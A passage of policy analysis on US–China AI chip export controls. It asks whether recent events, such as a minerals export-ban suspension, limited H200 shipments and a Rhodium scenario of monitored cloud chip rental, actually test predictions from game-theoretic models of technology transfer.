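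Mutual dependence may have limited the escalation, which would be consistent with the models. China had suspended a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November. The wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought China would want to avoid new controls on rare earths because they would destroy the truce. A few weeks of restraint is not enough to show that the threat works.

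Several predictions have not really been tested. H200 exports to China could have tested whether a partial transfer can be a leader's worst option, as in the model of Camacho and colleagues, but too few chips arrived to affect China's AI industry much. The public accusations are about copying models' answers and smuggling chips, not stealing weights, so they can't show whether lawful access reduces attempts at weight theft.

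Rhodium's scenario in which Chinese laboratories rent advanced chips through American cloud companies would come closest to testing whether lawful access reduces smuggling. The laboratories' access would be monitored, and they could lose it if they broke the rules. If smuggling fell, it would still be hard to tell whether lawful access was the cause, because Rhodium assumes that the United States would close the illegal routes at the same time.
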